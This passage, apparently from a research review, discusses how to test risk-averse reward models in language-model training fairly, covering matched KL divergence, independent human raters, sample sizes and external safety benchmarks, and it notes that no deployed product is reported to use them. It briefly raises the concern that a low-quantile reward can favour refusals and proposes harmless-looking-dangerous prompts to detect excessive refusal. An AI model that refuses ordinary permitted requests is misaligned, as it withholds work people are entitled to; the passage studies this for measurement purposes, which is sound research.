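The result also may not carry over to a low quantile. PURM penalises overlap with other scores, so a refusal gets no special advantage from being inoffensive. A low quantile gives the refusal that advantage whenever people object more strongly to the full answer. Dorka's cautious policy could have shown whether this happens, but the experiment doesn't include refusal rates.

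### What an independent test would measure

A fair test would train several policies on the mean and several on a cautious score from the same reward model, then compare them at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Otherwise the cautious policies might look safer only because they had changed less. This could have happened in the QRM experiment, because using the utility also changes how strongly the KL penalty acts.

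A test of risk-averse training should mainly count bad completions, as judged by people whose ratings weren't used in training. Several people would have to rate each completion. If risk-averse training cut the share of bad completions from 2% to 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 completions from each kind of policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A test with a few hundred completions would probably miss it.

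Testing the policy on external safety benchmarks would also help. *CleanRM* (2026), which corrects wrong labels in preference data, trained policies with GRPO on several reward models and scored them on three separate safety benchmarks. For Qwen3-8B, the ordinary reward model led to safety scores of 0.665, 0.287 and 0.595, and CleanRM raised the second by 79.5%. The same procedure would work for a cautious score, but it would also need a matching set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, to catch excessive refusals.

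Such a test should also compare different measures of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* observes that most studies adopt a single method without evaluating it systematically. It compares reward models but doesn't train policies on them. Nobody has compared QRM's utility, DPL's 0.01-quantile and PURM's overlap penalty on the same policy.

### Use in deployed systems

None of these experiments involved a deployed product. In a February 2024 footnote, Li and colleagues wrote that they were looking for commercial partners to test their method, DPRM, in a real business, but their policies were trained on the mean and so weren't risk-averse.

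Companies have since taken part in the research. URM has co-authors at Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, and both PURM and UARM have co-authors at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. None of the three papers reports using these reward models to train a publicly available model.
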